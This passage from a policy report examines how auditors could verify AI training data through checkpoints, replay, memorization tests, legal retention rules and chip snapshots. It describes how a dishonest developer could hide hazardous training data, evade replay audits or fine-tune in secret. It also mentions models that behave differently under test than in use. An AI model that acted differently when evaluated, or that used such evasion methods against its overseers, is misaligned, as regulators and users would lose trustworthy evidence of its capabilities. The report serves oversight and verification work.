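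In *Train Once, Answer All*, including test questions throughout a training run raised accuracy on those questions by about 1 point with four copies of each and by 19 points with 144. The same run included an experiment in which software controlled how quickly the model learned invented facts. Every 1,000 steps, the software measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often they appeared in later training data. The probability stayed close to a curve the researchers had chosen in advance, and the finished model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly. The experiment used only 26 million of the run's 210 billion tokens. A dishonest developer could use the same method to make its model's hazardous knowledge grow as smoothly as its knowledge of permitted subjects, although this would put hidden text in more of the segments that an auditor might replay.

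A model's test results may also understate its capabilities. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that evaluators can no longer assume that a model behaves the same way under test as in use.

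## What laws and proposals require developers to keep and disclose

All of these tests need files that the developer may have deleted before an audit. Developers save checkpoints to restart after a hardware failure or undo a mistake, and they have little reason to keep most of them once the model works.

### How much storage the tests need

Memorization tests, capability curves and comparisons of activations need only the weights at each checkpoint and the documents to test. Exact replay needs the full training state.

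Developers usually store a model's working weights as 16-bit numbers, which take up 2 bytes each. The full state typically adds a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages, at 4 bytes each, for a total of 14 bytes per weight. *ExCP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports checkpoint sizes close to this. A checkpoint of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes up 2.3 terabytes, or about 13 bytes per weight, and one of a Huawei model with 7 billion weights takes up 99 gigabytes, or about 14 bytes per weight.

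The table applies these figures to a model with one trillion weights, trained like the imagined frontier model on 10 trillion tokens in 500,000 updates.

| | 100 checkpoints | 1,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for weights only | 200 terabytes | 2,000 terabytes |
| Storage for the full state | 1,400 terabytes | 14,000 terabytes |
| Updates per segment | 5,000 | 500 |
| Tokens per segment | 100 billion | 10 billion |
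| Computation to replay one segment | 1% of the run | 0.1% of the run |

The training text itself would add only about 40 terabytes.

Li and colleagues estimate that storing 11 terabytes of checkpoints for the largest Pythia model on an ordinary cloud server would cost $5,000 a month. At that rate, the largest collection in the table, at 14,000 terabytes, would cost about $6.4 million a month. Archive storage, which is meant for files that nobody needs quickly, is far cheaper. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, the largest collection would cost $280,000 a month, or about $34 million over ten years, and the smallest would cost less than $500,000 over ten years.

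### How far apart the checkpoints should be

Closer checkpoints do little to improve an auditor's chance of catching a developer by replaying random segments. Suppose the developer hid batches in ten widely separated places and the auditor can replay 1% of the run. With 100 segments, ten are false and the auditor replays one, which gives a 10% chance of detection. With 1,000 segments, ten are still false and the auditor replays ten, which gives a 9.6% chance.

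More frequent checkpoints also make concentrated hazardous data easier to detect. If a developer put 300 million hazardous tokens in one part of the training run, they would make up 0.3% of a 100-billion-token segment but 3% of a 10-billion-token segment. The smallest share that Choi and colleagues caught with noisy replay was about 3%. Investigating a suspicious segment would also take a tenth as much computation if it were the shorter length.

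More frequent checkpoints also help memorization tests. An auditor can date a set of documents only to the segment between two checkpoints, and the trace may fade before the second one is saved. In the OLMo experiment, 39% of the peak trace remained after 4,000 to 6,000 steps. If a frontier model forgot at the same rate per step, documents from the start of a 5,000-step segment would lose more than half their trace by the next checkpoint. Longer intervals also loosen the upper bound on skipped data.

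A developer could save the weights 1,000 times but the full state only every tenth time, which would take 3,200 terabytes instead of the 14,000 needed to save the full state every time. The auditor could run memorization tests at every checkpoint. When replaying training from one full state to the next, the auditor could also compare the replayed weights with the nine sets saved in between.

Choi and colleagues suggest another way to save storage. The auditor picks a long segment, and the developer reruns it on its own machines, saving checkpoints much more often. The auditor then tests the shorter segments in the same way. This also helps an auditor who cannot afford much of the developer's hardware. A dishonest developer would have to reuse the hidden data to reach the recorded weights, but it could again confine that data to one short stretch. The auditor would still need luck to replay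 that stretch, although 15 hidden batches would be easier to notice among 50 updates than among 5,000.

### Compression and fingerprints

The ExCP method compresses checkpoints by storing only the difference between each set of weights and the previous one. It sets small differences to zero, discards many of the running averages and rounds the rest to a few shared values. For a Pythia model with 410 million weights, this reduced storage by a factor of about 70, with almost no effect on test scores. The same factor would reduce 14,000 terabytes to about 200.

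The restored checkpoints are only approximate, however, so a replay started from one could not match the original run bit for bit. Memorization tests might also become less reliable, because a single document changes the weights very little and the method removes small changes. Li and colleagues tested whether training could resume from a compressed checkpoint, a much easier requirement to meet. If a rule allowed this kind of compression, an auditor could receive checkpoints that work as models but are poor evidence of what data was used in training.

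Storing a 32-byte hash of the full state after each of the 500,000 updates takes only 16 megabytes. If training is exactly repeatable, the developer can delete most of its checkpoints, because it can recompute any of them from the last full state it kept before that point and show that the result has the recorded hash. The fingerprints in Training Witnesses also make it unnecessary to store every state. But an auditor cannot run a memorization test on a hash, so the developer has to keep some of the weights.

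### What European law requires

The European Union has detailed rules in force, but they require descriptions of training rather than the training files themselves. *Article 53* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's July 2026 text, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, which include the type and origin of the training data, the filtering methods and the number of data points, but it does not mention checkpoints. Open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk.

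Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its transparency chapter includes a documentation form, and its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. The Act also requires all providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content.

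| Record | What it covers | How long | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Outline of training; type and origin of data | 10 years after release, under the code | AI Office and, through it, national authorities |
| Safety documentation | Architecture, evaluations and safety measures | At least 10 years after release, under the code | AI Office |
| Incident records | Causes and effects of serious incidents | At least 5 years, under the code | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
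| Training summary | Main datasets and most heavily scraped websites | Public by the time of release | Everyone |

The code's form recommends 400 words for the description of the training process. A developer that counts data filtering as a safety measure would have to describe it in detail in the safety documentation, but storing that documentation for ten years would not make a false description easier to check. The code's instruction that companies protect their records from "unintended alterations" does not cover deliberate changes by the developer.

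The public summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to give the amount of data only within three very broad ranges, and does not require them to disclose the exact mix of sources. For scraped text, developers list the top 10% of websites by amount of content. A few thousand pathogen texts could easily come from websites outside that list, even if the developer filled it in honestly. The AI Office can check whether a developer completed the form correctly, but will not check whether specific content was in the training data.

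The duty to publish summaries has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and companies have until August 2, 2027, to publish them for older models. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission might be able to obtain more under its other powers. Article 91 lets it demand any information it needs to assess compliance, and a company that supplies misleading information faces a fine. If that information is not enough, Article 92, which also applies from August 2, 2026, allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, send independent experts, and request access through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code." A regulator could argue that this wording covers checkpoints. Even if a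 court agreed, the power to request checkpoints would not require companies to keep them.

### What American states require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. The biggest of these companies must publish a safety framework, and all covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. If a developer redacts a published document, it must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require developers to keep their training data or checkpoints, or to give an outside auditor access.

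SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons. A developer that lied about filtering pathogen texts out of its training data might therefore break the law, but the state would need evidence of the lie, and the developer is allowed to delete the records that could provide it. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets.

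New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but does not require them to keep a series of checkpoints.

### Surprise snapshots from the chips

Shavit's 2023 proposal would require developers to keep far more, and would give inspectors evidence that the developer does not control. Software built into each AI chip would pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer would store the copy, and the chip would either store a hash of the copy or send the hash to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing must be random because the developer could otherwise load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

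The developer would also keep a training transcript for every run that might appear in a snapshot, including small runs, because inspectors cannot tell from a fragment of weights how large the run was. Inspectors would choose chips at random, visit the data center or have the chips brought to a neutral site, and look for signs of tampering. The developer would then have to produce a transcript that accounts for each snapshot the inspectors found.

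Shavit calculates how many chips they would need to inspect. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 314 of them for a year on a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ operations. With a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95% chance of recording at least one in 30 days. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is therefore

314 ÷ 100,000 × 0.95 ≈ 0.003

and 771 inspections a year would have a 90% chance of finding some. To find a run of that size anywhere in the world, assuming ten million chips that are three times as fast, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. Shavit estimates that this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

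Within one country, the government would carry out the inspections. Under a treaty, other governments or an international body could do so, and a consortium of states would keep a register of who owns each chip. Chips already sold may lack the necessary security features, and Shavit acknowledges that it may not be possible to add them or to find every chip.

### Secrecy and cost

A developer has good reasons not to hand over a full transcript. The final weights are often its most valuable asset, and anyone who stole the full training state could continue the training. The data may include licensed or personal text, and the data order and training settings reveal how the company trains its models. Keeping checkpoints for ten years also prolongs the risk of theft. A stolen checkpoint from before safety training may be especially dangerous, because that model has not learned to refuse harmful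 requests.

European rules require officials who receive documentation to keep it confidential. The Commission also designed the public summary to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models," which an auditor needs to know to replay a segment of training.

Shavit's proposal and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* both include the option of a cluster that both sides trust. This would ease the conflict because only the results would leave the cluster. It would also protect the regulator's secrets. To test for 25,000 pathogen texts, the auditor needs copies of them, and giving those copies to a developer would defeat part of the purpose of excluding them from the training data.

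The cluster would have to be large, though. If the frontier run used 100,000 chips for 90 days, replaying 1% of it would take 1,000 similar chips another 90 days. Exact replay would usually also require the developer's type of chip. Shavit notes that such clusters may be hard to maintain.

Storage should not be much of a burden on small developers, because smaller models have smaller checkpoints. Eleven full checkpoints of the small run would take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Staff time, security and repeatable software are harder to scale down. The EU makes some allowance for this by letting small companies list fewer websites in their summaries. Shavit would exempt consumer hardware and suggests that companies would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. He also points to evidence from arms control that very strict verification can make countries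 less willing to comply.

Honest developers could benefit in return. At present, a company that spends money on filtering its training data cannot prove to customers or regulators that it did so, and its competitors can make the same claim without filtering. It also cannot tell whether competitors keep to the limits it accepts for itself.

### Records written after training

A long retention period does little good if the developer can write the record at the end. The European code requires the documentation to be complete only when the model reaches the market, and by then the developer knows what it wants to hide. It could spend months after training looking for a harmless explanation of each segment.

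A rule could prevent this by making the developer deposit hashes with an outside party as it goes along:

1. Before training, it deposits the hash of the ordered dataset and the settings.
2. Each time it saves a checkpoint, it deposits the hash within, say, an hour.
3. After training, it deposits the hash of the final model.
4. Only then does the auditor choose which segments to test.

The developer of the small run would then have to commit to W7 before finishing W8. It could not later invent a smoother path or replace the dataset with one chosen to fit the final weights. With the chip snapshots in Shavit's proposal, the declared run would also have to pass through weights that the developer had not known the chips would record.

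Even with timely deposits, the auditor still needs replay to detect documents that the developer left out of the hashed dataset from the start.

Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that laws such as the EU AI Act rely on trusting developers' claims, and they describe a system that would reduce this reliance. It uses a security module found in most servers to certify which software was running and to tie hashes of the data and the training procedure to the resulting weights. If the module is secure and the certified software trains only on the listed data, the certificate would also rule out training on undeclared documents. But the system works only for fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it when the paper was published.

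### Training after the last declared checkpoint

A developer can also keep a perfect record of an honest run and then continue training in secret. In the small run, the developer could fine-tune W10 on the pathogen texts and release the result. The auditor might replay all ten segments and find no fault, because no test on W0 to W10 could detect the later training.

The auditor therefore has to confirm that the released model is the last checkpoint in the record. For weights that anyone can download, comparing hashes is enough. The European form asks for such a hash "where available," but for a model that runs only on the company's own servers, it accepts a web address as evidence of authenticity. The address does not identify the weights in use, and the company could change them at any time. An auditor would need access to the servers and would have to repeat the check after each update.

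A released model often differs from the last pretraining checkpoint, even when the developer is honest. Most models go through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and companies often round the weights to make the model cheaper to run. The transcript has to cover all these steps so that the auditor can trace the changes from that checkpoint to the released file. It also has to cover any separate add-on weights, because a developer could do the hazardous training in a LoRA add-on and leave the main file and its hash unchanged.

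Shavit noticed a related trick, in which a developer reports one long run as several short ones, each supposedly "initialized" where the last one ended. Requiring every run to start from weights produced by a public random-number generator would prevent this, but would also rule out fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model. For fine-tuning, the rule would instead have to require a link to the earlier model's transcript.

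Under European law, a company that trains a released model on new data must update its training-data summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. But the rule relies on the company to report the new training, so it does not expose a developer that keeps the new data secret.

Chip inspections would probably miss it too. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning a model with one trillion weights on 305 million tokens, the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*, would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations. That is roughly 1/5,000 of the operations in Shavit's example of a forbidden run, and one chip of the kind he assumes could do it in 21 days. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days, the job would leave about two snapshots, and an inspector would have to choose the right chip out of 100,000 to find one.
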